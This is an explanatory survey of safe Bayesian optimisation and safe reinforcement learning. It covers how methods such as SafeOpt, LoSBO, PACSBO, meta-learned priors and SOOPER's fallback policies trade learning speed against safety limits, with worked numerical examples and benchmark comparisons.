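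| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

Replacing the rule of thumb with the correct bound eliminated the violations, but it reduced final performance by about 6 percentage points and prevented almost a third of the runs from starting. Doubling the bound reduced performance by about 6 more points without improving safety further. An operator who doesn't know the norm can't tell which of these rows applies to the machine.

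Assumptions other than the norm can also fail. When the model's length scale was four times too long, SafeOpt violated the safety limit even though its bound was the curve's true norm.

### Relying on steepness alone

The last row of the table is the paper's own solution, LoSBO, short for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation". (L is known as a Lipschitz constant.) LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among safe settings, but not to decide which settings are safe. For that it needs only L and a number E, the largest error that a reading can have. After a reading y, it certifies every setting for which

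y − E − L × distance ≥ safety threshold.

With a threshold of 0, an L of 1 and an E of 0.2, a reading of 1.1 certifies every setting within 0.9 units as safe. This is because the true value at the tried setting is at least y − E, or 0.9, and can fall by at most L for each unit of distance. If L and E are both right, LoSBO is certain never to try an unsafe setting, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. Engineers can also adjust β freely to speed up the search, since it no longer affects safety.

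LoSBO did well partly because of the information it was given. The program that ran the tests measured the steepest slope of each true curve and added 10% to get L, and it drew the errors from a known range. Real operators don't have the true curve or a known error range. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation, since estimating it on the machine would require trials already known to be safe. Setting L ten times too high makes the search across the dial take ten times as many steps, while setting it too low can make LoSBO break the limit on its first move. Still, an engineer can at least discuss how fast strain rises with speed, but not how large the RKHS norm is.

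The choice of E can also stop the search. A safe setting close to the limit may give a reading below it and set off a needless emergency stop. To avoid this, in the paper's tests E is set to twice the largest real error. If errors can reach 0.1, E is 0.2. The highest possible reading is 0.1 above the true value, so after subtracting 0.2 the learner can count on at most the true margin minus 0.1. On a single dial, a stretch with a margin below 0.1 therefore blocks the learner, however many readings it takes.

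LoSBO isn't guaranteed to explore well, and according to the paper, there may be unusual curves on which it wouldn't. Like SafeOpt, it has to check a grid of settings. At the resolution of the quadrotor experiment, two settings give 10,000 combinations, but six would give a trillion. The paper therefore introduces a variant that doesn't need a grid and reports tests of it with up to ten settings.

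### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that L and the noise bound are usually unknown too. Their algorithm keeps the RKHS norm but estimates it again after each trial:

1. It generates many random curves that agree with the readings so far, apart from noise. Because it builds these curves from kernel bumps, it can calculate their norms.
2. It averages the norms and adds an allowance for having generated only a limited number of curves.
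3. It compares the result with the prediction of a small neural network trained on artificial curves. If the prediction is lower, it generates more curves and, if necessary, multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.
4. It runs SafeOpt's steps with the resulting bound, both for the whole range and for smaller regions around the readings, where the curve may be smoother.

In three examples where the true norm was 1, the bound had to be at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Unlike a learner with a fixed guess, this one starts out cautious and can become less so as it gathers data. In another simulation, where the true norm was 2, SafeOpt explored more slowly than PACSBO with a bound of 10 and tried unsafe settings with a bound of 0.4.

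The guarantee requires the average norm of the random curves to be at least as large as the norm of the true curve. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, there are few readings, and the designer has allowed only small weights for the bumps.

The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues uses the ranking of the norms instead of their average. It generates 1,000 random curves, discards the roughly 8% with the largest norms as outliers and takes the largest norm that remains, unless a neural network predicts a higher one. With the paper's settings, there is 99% confidence that the resulting bound has at least a 90% probability of being high enough. After allowing for noise, the guaranteed probability of a run without violations is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is much weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees when its norm bound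 is correct.

The experiments went better than the guarantee requires. The estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 artificial curves. In six simulated control tasks, the learner had to correct a policy after a change in its surroundings, such as wind acting on a lunar lander. The new method improved performance in all six without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt often broke the limit when its norm bound was low, and mostly explored little or stopped early when the bound was high. On a real inverted pendulum, the new method improved the balancing controller in 30 trials, all safe.

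However, the 200 curves were a favourable test. The researchers built them from random bumps, much as the algorithm builds its own curves, and took readings from across the whole range. A safe learner takes readings only where it has already established that doing so is safe. If the true curve is gentle there but has a cliff just outside, the readings won't reveal the cliff, and the random curves will include such cliffs only if the designer's method for generating them produces cliffs.

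The guarantee assumes that the true curve's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues accept that this amounts to a prior. Their method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about what kinds of curves are likely, which data can then refine. Records from similar machines could improve the guess about curves.

### Allowing a few failures

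All these methods aim to avoid every violation. When a failed trial only wastes some time or breaks a cheap part, the operator may prefer to accept a few failures. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an industrial drill. A few bad settings may break drill bits, but the failures help the learner find a way to drill faster.

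The algorithm starts with a fixed budget of trials and failures, and doesn't need a safe starting set. It looks for settings where the performance curve is likely to cross its estimate of the best achievable value. As long as trials succeed, it gradually lowers the required probability of safety towards 1%. Each failure raises the requirement again, more sharply when few failures remain in the budget. When the requirement is low, the algorithm can jump to distant regions that SafeOpt could never certify as safe. Once it has used up its failures, it tries only settings that are at least 99% likely to be safe according to its model.

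Marco and colleagues compared this algorithm with two others that also tolerate failures but don't take the remaining budget into account. Each had 100 trials and could fail 10 times. On a standard test problem with six settings, its best safe result fell short of the optimum by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.14 and 0.33 for the other two. About 90 of its trials per run were safe, compared with 61 and 68 for the others. On a harder problem with ten settings, the shortfalls were 0.70, 0.74 and 0.75, so planning the use of failures made little difference. The algorithm also found a better controller than the other two for a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 15 failures allowed in 100 trials.

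These figures don't show how much allowing a failure speeds up learning, because the comparison leaves out SafeOpt and every other method that aims for no failures. The advantage should be greatest where a narrow or unsafe stretch separates the starting point from better settings. On the dial with the narrow stretch at 4.9, a learner allowed one failure can try setting 8 directly, which turns out to be safe.

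The model's estimates of risk still depend on its smoothness assumptions. Even if each trial must be at least 99% likely to be safe, a failure can become likely over many trials. If every trial carried an independent 1% risk, 100 trials would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. When the cart fails, someone has to put it back in position. If a failure would destroy the machine, the operator can't allow even one, and the learner again needs a reliable bound on how fast safety can change.

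## Priors learned from earlier tasks

An engineer who can't work out from physics how quickly a machine's safety changes may still have records of tuning it under other conditions. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues developed a method that turns such records into a prior for the next task. They ran the same safe tuning algorithms with and without this learned prior, so their experiments are a fairly direct test of how a better prior affects the learning speed lost to caution.

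### Calibration and sharpness

The method starts with a generic Gaussian process and needs values for its length scale and variance. The variance sets how far the curve may depart from its average. If the length scale is too long or the variance too small, the learner may try unsafe settings. If the length scale is too short or the variance too large, the learner needs extra trials.

Rothfuss and colleagues choose the two numbers by replaying the earlier tasks. The program gives the model the first few readings from a task, has it predict the rest, and counts how many of the rest fall within its confidence intervals. The model is calibrated at the 90% level if its 90% intervals contain at least 90% of those readings, for example 45 out of 50. The calibration score is the share of 20 confidence levels, from 80% to 100%, at which the model passes this test. The program averages the score over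 all tasks and all possible points for splitting the readings.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model with extremely wide intervals would pass every test without ever certifying a new setting. The program therefore also measures sharpness, using the average standard deviation of the predictions, and solves

minimise the average standard deviation, subject to an average calibration score of 1.

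A score of 1 means the model passed at every level in every replay. For the performance curve, a score of 0.95 is enough, because errors there don't endanger the machine.

The search is quick because a larger variance or a shorter length scale almost always improves calibration and reduces sharpness. If a pair of values fails the calibration test, the program can rule out every pair with a smaller variance and a longer length scale. If a pair passes, the program can skip every pair with a larger variance and a shorter length scale, because those would be less sharp. On data from a positioning machine, 20 tests were enough to get very close to the best pair.

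Rothfuss and colleagues also tried a grid of pairs in 200-trial tuning runs. None of the pairs that passed the calibration test led to a violation. However, the earlier records came from cautious runs and contained only safe settings, so the replays never tested a prediction about a setting beyond the limit. The test also counts individual readings, while SafeOpt's formal guarantee requires the confidence band to contain the whole curve.

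### Learning where the hazards are

The length scale and variance describe how quickly safety changes, but not which settings are dangerous. Neural networks then learn an average curve and a pattern of correlations from the earlier tasks.

Suppose the generic prior gives every untried setting an estimated safety margin of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that subtracts two standard deviations gets −2, so it has to approach the setting gradually. If similar settings were safe in the earlier tasks, the learned prior might give an estimate of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner then gets 0.5 and can try the setting at once.

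Such a prior can easily be overconfident where there are few records. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, found this problem in earlier methods, which restricted the learned model's internal parameters but not its predictions. Their algorithm, F-PACOH, compares the learned prior's predictions with those of the generic prior at settings that include random ones from the whole range. For n tasks with T readings each, training minimises the average over all tasks of

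misfit to the task's records + (1/√n + 1/(nT)) × difference from the generic prior.

The first term can outweigh the second where there are many records. Where there are none, only the second term matters, so the learned prior reverts to the generic one and the learner becomes cautious again.

The weight on the second term depends mainly on the number of tasks. It is 0.317 for 10 tasks of 100 readings each and 0.158 for 40 such tasks, and doubling the readings per task hardly changes it. In an experiment in the 2022 paper, doubling the number of tasks likewise improved results much more than doubling the readings per task. When there are many settings to tune, the records cover only a small part of the range, so most of the learned prior is generic and learning is slow again.

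### What the learned prior saved

Rothfuss and colleagues tested the full method on two artificial problems with two settings each, and on a high-precision positioning machine used to inspect semiconductor wafers. They used both a simulation of the machine and the real one. The learner adjusted three controller settings to reduce the position error while keeping vibration below a limit. Each task was a movement of a different size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres.

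The earlier data came from running SafeOpt with cautious assumptions on 40 tasks of 100 trials each for the first artificial problem, 40 of 200 for the second and 20 of 400 for the machine. On new tasks, the researchers compared SafeOpt and GoOSE with and without the learned prior. GoOSE is a related algorithm that expands the safe set only towards settings that look promising.

The versions without the learned prior still used a length scale and variance chosen from the earlier records, so the comparison measures only what the neural networks added. An engineer with no records would probably have had to start with a more cautious model and might have gained more from the learned prior.

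Both algorithms found good settings much faster with the learned prior, in simulation and on the real machine, where the charts cover about 40 trials. The paper doesn't give a figure for the speedup. In its most precise comparison, on the first artificial problem, GoOSE's best guess was still more than 0.1 short of the optimum after 100 trials. With the learned prior, the shortfall was about 0.02 or less, even with only 1,000 earlier trials. The remaining error was therefore at least about five times smaller after the same number of trials, but learning was not necessarily five times faster.

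No run violated the safety limit, with or without the learned prior. But each method was run five times on each of at least four new tasks, and 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate failure rate. Even if the runs were independent, a method with a 14% chance of a violation in each run would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without one. SafeOpt's formal guarantee adds little reassurance. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* points out that practical versions of the algorithm typically rely on rules of thumb that invalidate the guarantee.

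### When the earlier trials pay for themselves

The faster learning on new tasks leaves out the 4,000 to 8,000 trials that produced the prior. If someone runs those trials only to learn a prior, the number of new tasks needed to recover the cost is

K = C / (a − b),

where C is the number of trials spent on the prior, a is the number a new task takes without it, and b is the number it takes with it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the learned prior reduces the trials per task from 100 to 20. A prior that took 4,000 trials then pays for itself after 50 new tasks, and one that took 1,000 after 13. If the prior saves only 10 trials per task, the 4,000-trial version needs 400 new tasks.

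The calculation is more favourable if the earlier tasks had to be done anyway, because only the additional trials then count towards C. If 40 earlier tasks each needed 100 trials for their own purposes, using their records adds nothing to C. If 20 tasks each needed 100 trials but the engineers ran 400 on each to collect more data, C is 20 × 300 = 6,000, and a saving of 80 trials per new task makes up for this after 75 new tasks. A simulated trial adds only a fraction of a real trial to C. Rothfuss and colleagues don't specify whether the machine's earlier data came from the simulation or the real machine. Computing the prior took comparatively little time, about six minutes for 20 tasks of 400 readings.

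The formula also needs to allow for accidents that the learned prior causes. If u is the added probability of an accident per new task and D is the damage, expressed as a number of trials, then

K = C / (a − b − uD).

With C at 4,000, a saving of 80 trials per task, u at 1% and D at 2,000, the prior's net savings reach C after 67 tasks instead of 50, and they never reach it if D is 8,000 or more.

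### When the new task is different

Rothfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsafe if there is too little data from earlier tasks or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones. The pull towards the generic prior helps with the first problem but not much with the second. Suppose a worn bearing makes the machine vibrate dangerously at settings that were safe in all 20 earlier tasks. Because there are many records for those settings, the learned prior has little uncertainty about them. With an estimate of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner calculates a risk of about 0.1% and may break the limit on its first trial.

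The learned prior is then wrong, and the calibration score can't reveal this because it comes entirely from the old tasks. A cautious engineer could first test the new machine at settings known to be safe and check whether the readings match the predictions. This would detect a general change in the machine, but not one that appears only at untested settings.

### Data from one related machine

Engineers often have records from one similar machine instead of dozens of tasks. They commonly model the old and new machines together and estimate how strongly their safety curves are correlated. A reading from the old machine then counts as evidence about the new one, but weaker evidence than a direct reading.

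Evidence from earlier tasks can get a learner past the dead ends described in the previous section. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove that a learner using a standard Gaussian process can't certify settings as safe beyond a certain distance from its own data. In their example, with ten readings and a length scale of 0.126, this distance is at most 0.563, so the learner can't reach a second safe region more than 0.7 away. With data from a related task that was safe in both regions, it can certify settings in the second without crossing the unsafe gap between them.

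Li and colleagues tested their method on four artificial problems and two sets of engine data. One engine test used 500 readings from a related engine, 20 initial readings from the new one and 200 further trials. The method generally learned faster and explored more of the safe range than a learner without the related data, and was similarly safe. For three of the artificial problems, however, the researchers kept only cases in which each separate safe region was also safe in the related task. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens when settings that were safe in the related task are unsafe in the new one.

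A simplified physical model can take the place of the old machine. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2024), in *Towards safe multi-task Bayesian optimization*, combine easily obtained readings from such a model with readings from the real system, which are harder to obtain. Their algorithm calculates a range of plausible similarities between the two from the data and widens its safety bounds accordingly, so the similarity doesn't have to be known in advance. In simulations, this sped up tuning considerably, depending on how accurate the simplified model was.

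Data can also carry over between uses of the same machine. Widmer, Kang and colleagues tuned six controller settings on a four-legged robot in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2023). In simulation, sharing data between gaits clearly improved performance. On the real robot, the algorithm tuned a trot and a crawl in 50 trials each, with no unsafe trials. It still needed a safe starting controller for each gait and known limits on how quickly safety could change.

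All these methods depend on judging correctly how similar the tasks are. Suppose the old machine's safety margin at some setting was measured exactly as 1, and the prior for each machine's margin has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the learner assumes a correlation of 0.95 between the two margins, its estimate for the new machine is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.31. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 0.33, which is still positive, so the learner tries the setting and puts the risk of a negative margin at about 0.1%. If the correlation is really 0.7, the estimate should be 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the risk is about 16%.

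The correlation between tasks is hard to estimate. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that the standard method gets it wrong even when one task's curve is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other's. One reason is that programs usually put each task's readings on a common scale first, which introduces errors when there are few readings. Another is that the estimate improves only slowly as data accumulate. Testing both tasks at the same settings and ruling out negative correlations helped in simple cases, but the method still failed in harder ones.

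In ordinary tuning, misjudging the correlation between tasks mainly wastes trials, but under a safety limit it can cause an accident. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) describes "negative transfer" as when using old data gives worse results on the new task than using the new data alone. There is still no principled rule for when a learner should ignore the old data, a gap that *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* lists as an open problem. *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer* (2025) proves that a fixed set of old data can speed up learning on a new task, but doesn't consider safety limits.

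### Pretrained models as priors

If there are no records from similar machines, a model trained on other data might supply the prior. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) trains a neural network on simulated random curves to choose safe and informative trials. The network chooses much faster than the usual calculations, with similar learning quality. However, it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed on the machine, and the simulated curves still depend on an assumption about smoothness.

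Large language models can draw on much broader knowledge. In *LLINBO* (2025), a language model suggests early trials, and a statistical model increasingly takes over as data accumulate. The language model's knowledge serves as a prior about which settings will perform well, not about which are safe.

Other researchers have used image models to warn of hazards. CLIP, a model released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a caption, such as one describing a car about to crash. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes a simulated race in which CLIP's danger score rose several steps before a collision. If such warnings were reliable, a learner could recognise a hazard before its first accident, without data from similar tasks.

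Later tests gave little support for this. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added CLIP scores to the training of simulated drivers and counted catastrophes, meaning runs whose collision cost exceeded four times the permitted average. With CLIP, the share of such runs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest traffic setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. Some of the improvement may have come from drivers that did less. In the hardest setting, 28.6% of runs with CLIP had no collision cost but earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% of runs without it. In a separate racing simulation, none of the CLIP scores rose before collisions.

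In a follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming examined a confidence score calculated from CLIP's matches with captions about safety and danger. The score fell about 20 steps before contact, but the fall was large when obstacles were far away and indistinguishable from zero when they were near. Adding negations to the safe captions made almost no difference. The score mainly measured how closely the picture resembled a racing car on a track, so it fell when the car went off course, whether or not an obstacle was in view. Replacing the score with a constant during training produced nearly the same catastrophe rate, so the lower rate was not evidence that the model had recognised hazards.

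These experiments used CLIP and, for some comparisons, a language-and-image model with 7 billion parameters. Both are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might recognise hazards better. A fair test would give the newer models recorded runs leading up to accidents and check whether their warnings depend on the hazard itself, as Tetteh and Fleming did with CLIP.

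## Robots that learn with a cautious fallback policy

SafeOpt and similar methods tune a handful of settings. A neural network that controls a robot has thousands of parameters or more, which is too many to check on a grid, and nobody knows how smoothly safety varies with them. Researchers who train such networks therefore often supply the prior as a fallback policy, which may drive slowly or take long detours. The speed of learning depends on how good this policy is and how accurately the learner can predict what the policy would do.

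### What unconstrained learners gain and break

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for things like reaching goals and receive a separate penalty for touching hazards. It let researchers compare learners that keep to a penalty limit with learners that ignore it on the same tasks. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a newer set of such tasks that runs on graphics processors, up to 200 times as fast as comparable earlier ones. In one recorded run of a navigation task, a robot trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores penalties, drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. A robot trained with CRPO, which works on reducing the penalty whenever its estimated value is above the limit, drove around most of the hazards and reached 31.

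CRPO and similar algorithms learn where the hazards are by running into them, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The damage can be reduced with a safety critic, a neural network that learns from experience to predict which actions lead to harm so that the learner can avoid them. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method, the conservative safety critics of Bharadhwaj and co-authors, has an upper bound on the probability that an update makes the policy unsafe.

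A conservative critic is designed to overestimate harm, and a larger overestimate makes learning safer but slower. Suppose the operators permit a 5% risk of failure and the critic adds 3 percentage points to its best estimate. If the original estimate is right, the critic blocks every action with a true risk above 2%, including permitted actions that might have led to a better policy. Without the addition, the learner could try those actions, but it would also try some forbidden ones whose risk the critic had underestimated. The critic must also be trained on examples of harm before it can predict any.

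### When to hand over control

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, forecasts the cost of one known policy instead. Its user supplies a fallback policy, a model of the robot with a stated range of uncertainty, and a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode. At each step t, the learner proposes an action and calculates

cost so far + γᵗ × forecast,

where the forecast is a pessimistic estimate of the total cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. The discount factor γ also applies to the cost so far. If the sum is below d, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action.

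SOOPER makes the forecast pessimistic by simulating the fallback policy in its best-guess model and adding to each step's cost an amount proportional to the model's uncertainty there. The model consists of several neural networks, and SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

Suppose the budget is 10, discounting is negligible, and a car has already incurred a cost of 4 by brushing against obstacles. The learner proposes turning into a short cut. The model predicts a further cost of 3 if the car makes the turn and then hands control to the fallback policy, and uncertainty adds 4. The total is 11, so the fallback policy takes over. Some episodes later, in the same situation, the networks' predictions for that part of the track differ less, and uncertainty adds only 2. The total is now 9, so the car may turn, although the hazard hasn't changed. With a vaguer prior,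 the uncertainty starts out larger, so the fallback policy stays in control for more of the early episodes.

### Bold exploration inside a model

SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where a crash does no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the handover rule would apply. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from that point. If the fallback policy would earn 20 and a safe route would earn 30, the learner gets more reward by finding that route.

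Wendl and colleagues also tested a version without these early endings. It received no signal that its plans would trigger the fallback policy, and its costs stayed high on both tasks. With the endings, handovers became less frequent as training went on.

Like SafeOpt, SOOPER may have to enlarge its safe set before it can reach the best policy. Many earlier methods do this in a first phase that ignores reward and visits the most uncertain situations. Wendl and colleagues point out that performance during that phase can be arbitrarily bad. SOOPER instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward in its simulated runs, so it can enlarge the safe set while working on the task. In a test with a cart that swings up a pole, regret was lowest with a medium bonus. The safe set stayed too small when the bonus was small, and SOOPER gave up reward for unnecessary exploration when it was large.

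### What the guarantees assume

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every episode. Their regret bound over N episodes is

R(N) ≤ constant × Γ^(7/2) × √N.

Γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much the data from all these episodes could reveal about the robot's dynamics. It is larger if the prior allows more complicated behaviour, and doubling it multiplies the bound by about 11. The bound guarantees that average regret per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is 2.1 after 200 episodes and 7.2 after a million. The bound is therefore little help in predicting how many episodes a real robot needs. It also has no explicit term for the quality of the fallback policy, so only experiments can show how much a poor fallback slows learning.

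The proofs require known limits on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. Engineers struggle to supply such a norm bound even when they tune a machine with only a few settings. The fallback policy has to stay within the budget under every model that the prior allows. From every state, its expected future cost must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. Otherwise the learner might have to hand over to the fallback in situations where the best policy would have been safe. In the practical version, the guarantee holds only if the disagreement between the networks covers the model's errors.

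### Better and worse fallback policies

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks that included walking, navigation and driving. They trained each fallback policy under altered physics, such as a different pole length, and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. SOOPER's average safety penalty stayed within the allowed limit throughout training on all five tasks. It also performed about as well as or better than every other method that stayed safe.

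SOOPER was then used to train a real remote-controlled car with a controller that acts 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and faster collisions incurred a larger penalty. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on simple physics. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and the average penalty stayed within the set limit during training. SOOPER also improved safely on a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

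The most direct comparison of fallback policies used a simulated robot that had learned to reach goals with a radius of 0.3 and now had to reach goals half that size. SOOPER learned fastest when it used the old policy as both its starting point and its fallback. A learner that started from the old policy but braked when in danger was also safe, though it learned more slowly. Learners that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, whether their fallback was the old policy or braking. A good starting point mattered more than a good fallback. The effect of the fallback is uncertain, because the braking learner also used a different rule for deciding when to intervene.

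In a harder navigation task, Wendl and colleagues trained three fallback policies for simulators with different degrees of inaccuracy. The policies differed in how cautious they were and how much they earned at the start. With each one, SOOPER stayed within the budget and eventually reached the best performance. A poorer fallback policy still adds to regret. Suppose the best safe policy earns 20 per episode, and a learner starts at its fallback policy's level and improves steadily to 20 over 100 episodes. Its total regret is 250 if the fallback policy earns 15, and 500 if it earns 10.

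Starting from a bold policy is less reliable. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies without a safety limit on the hardest versions of four tasks, then continued training with algorithms that respect one. This helped a walking robot, which had stayed too far below the limit when trained with it from the start. When a robot arm had to reach a target among hazards, all but one of the algorithms ended up above the limit.

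### When the fallback policy is not safe

In Wendl and colleagues' experiments, the fallback policies were safe to begin with, but the team also tested disturbances that were absent when the policies were trained. Adding random errors of up to 0.25 to commands ranging from −1 to 1 did not push the average cost over the limit. They explain that this works as long as the fallback policy is cautious enough to stay safe despite the errors.

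If the fallback policy is unsafe, the handover rule can still give it control. Suppose the budget is 10 and the model correctly forecasts that the fallback policy would incur a cost of 12 from the start. The rule then hands control to the fallback policy, even though that policy exceeds the budget, unless a proposed action would bring the forecast total below 10.

The result can be worse if the model is also wrong. Suppose engineers trained the fallback policy on a dry floor and the model does not allow for a wet one. The car has incurred a cost of 6, and the forecast for the rest of the run is 3.5, so the learner keeps exploring. But the floor is wet, so the fallback policy can't stop the car in time, and the remaining cost is 8, for a total of 14. If the fallback policy had driven from the start, the car might have been going slowly enough to avoid the obstacle. The learner took more risk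 because it relied on the fallback policy to stop the car.

SOOPER retrains its model after every episode, so its forecasts would rise after such an accident, but it does not change the fallback policy. If more data showed that the policy was unsafe, the engineers would have to supply another one.

### Other ways to explore safely

ActSafe starts from a set of safe policies. It first explores by running safe policies that visit the most uncertain situations, regardless of reward, and then maximises reward. ActSafe provably finds a nearly best policy, among those the learner can reach safely, after a finite number of exploratory episodes. The bound on this number grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length and ε is the permitted shortfall. Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the bound by at least 64.

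On two small simulated tasks, ActSafe had no safety violations but ended with less reward than two learners that were not pessimistic about danger. For robots that see only camera images, it began with 200,000 steps in which violations carried no penalty, because a network with random weights can't predict danger. These steps were less than 5% of the data but supplied the prior, and on a real robot people would have to supervise them.

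Vignola and colleagues' Sampling-Based Safe RL runs the policy that looks best, and explores purely for information only when that policy would yield too little. On a simulated pendulum, it reached a good policy in fewer episodes than ActSafe did, whether ActSafe used three or five purely exploratory episodes.

This method needs much more computation when the prior is vague, because the proof requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. For a system described by two numbers, with a 1% chance that no sample is close enough, the formula requires at least 250 samples if the model's error has an RKHS norm of at most 2. If the norm could be as high as 4, it requires at least 41 million. In practice, Vignola and colleagues used 30 sampled models for the small simulations and 5 neural networks for a real car, so the evidence for safety comes from the trials rather than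 the theorem.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026) try to limit the safety cost of exploration without certifying each policy in advance. Their algorithm, COX-Q, learns from old data as well as new, which reduces the number of trials it needs. It estimates a range of possible future costs, and controls the cost incurred in training by adjusting how far its exploratory actions may depart from its current policy.

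| Method | Prior | Trials | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Safe fallback policy and a model with a stated uncertainty | 200 episodes allowed in the test with smaller goals | Average cost within the budget in simulation and on the car |
| ActSafe | Safe starting policies; 200,000 unpenalised steps for camera tasks | 10 exploratory episodes on small tasks, thousands of episodes on camera tasks | None on small tasks; far fewer than other methods on camera tasks |
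| Sampling-Based Safe RL | Model with bounded error and at least one safe policy; 25,000 recorded steps for the car | 75 episodes on the car | None in the main simulations; average cost within the limit on the car |
| COX-Q | Cost estimates learned during training | High sample efficiency in speed-limit, navigation and driving tasks | Training cost kept under control, but not ruled out |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the tasks and the starting data differ. The car experiments were also repeated only a few times, five for SOOPER and three for Sampling-Based Safe RL. In their own simulations, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for an average final score extended about 40% either side of the average with three training runs and 22% with five.

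### Slow because of the limit or because of the algorithm

Most constrained learners in use have no fallback policy and need far more data. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of theirs for 500 million steps, which would take 96 days of continuous driving for a car that acts 60 times a second. They compared PPO with seven methods that take costs into account, on eight tasks with three levels of difficulty. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. For six of these tests, the table compares PPO with the safe method that got the most reward.

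| Task | PPO reward | PPO cost | Best safe reward | Cost of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running under a speed limit, easy | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 |
| Arm reaching among hazards, easy | 205.9 | 84.8 | 176.6 | 6.2 |
| Navigation, easy | 36.6 | 100.4 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| Pushing a block, easy | 64.5 | 227.7 | 64.3 | 24.4 |
| Navigation, medium | 30.0 | 97.3 | 73.3 | 24.6 |
| Six-legged walking with most feet off the ground, hard | 15.6 | 135.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

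The reward lost to safety thus ranged from almost none to almost all. On the medium navigation task, the safe method got more than twice as much reward as PPO. A limit cannot raise the highest possible reward, because a learner without one can use the same policy. PPO had therefore failed to find its best policy, and comparing it with a safe method does not measure how much reward the limit takes away. The walking result is also ambiguous, because there may be no good policy within the limit, or the algorithms may have failed to find one.

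Tuning made a large difference to the reward earned by PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that raises the penalty on costs while they exceed the limit. On the block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one setting, which restricts how far each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The reward rose from 25 to 81, while the cost stayed at about 25. With the original setting, the limit appeared to reduce the reward heavily, but with the new one PPO-Lagrangian earned more than PPO. They did not retune PPO in the same way, so how much the limit reduces the reward on this task remains unknown.

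The algorithm's design can also slow learning. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied a safety layer that weakens a robot's movements towards a limit. The original design also weakened movements away from the limit, so a robot near the edge of its permitted area had trouble getting back. They changed the layer so that it no longer weakened those movements. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 runs per experiment, robots then learned faster under the same limits, and violations remained close to zero. On the most complex task, air hockey with a full robot arm, an ordinary learner without the safety layer failed to learn. The layer contained knowledge about the robot and its surroundings that the ordinary learner could not use.

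Better estimates can help in the same way. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaced the usual Gaussian process with a simpler average of nearby readings. In small problems with a finite number of states, the resulting learner found nearly three times as many safe states as one using a Gaussian process, committed no violations and needed much less computation. The learner had to know how steeply safety could change, but not the RKHS norm.

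Tomilin and colleagues isolated the effect of the cost limit by training the same algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than loosening it to 35 increased reward. The stricter the limit already is, the more a further reduction is likely to lower reward.

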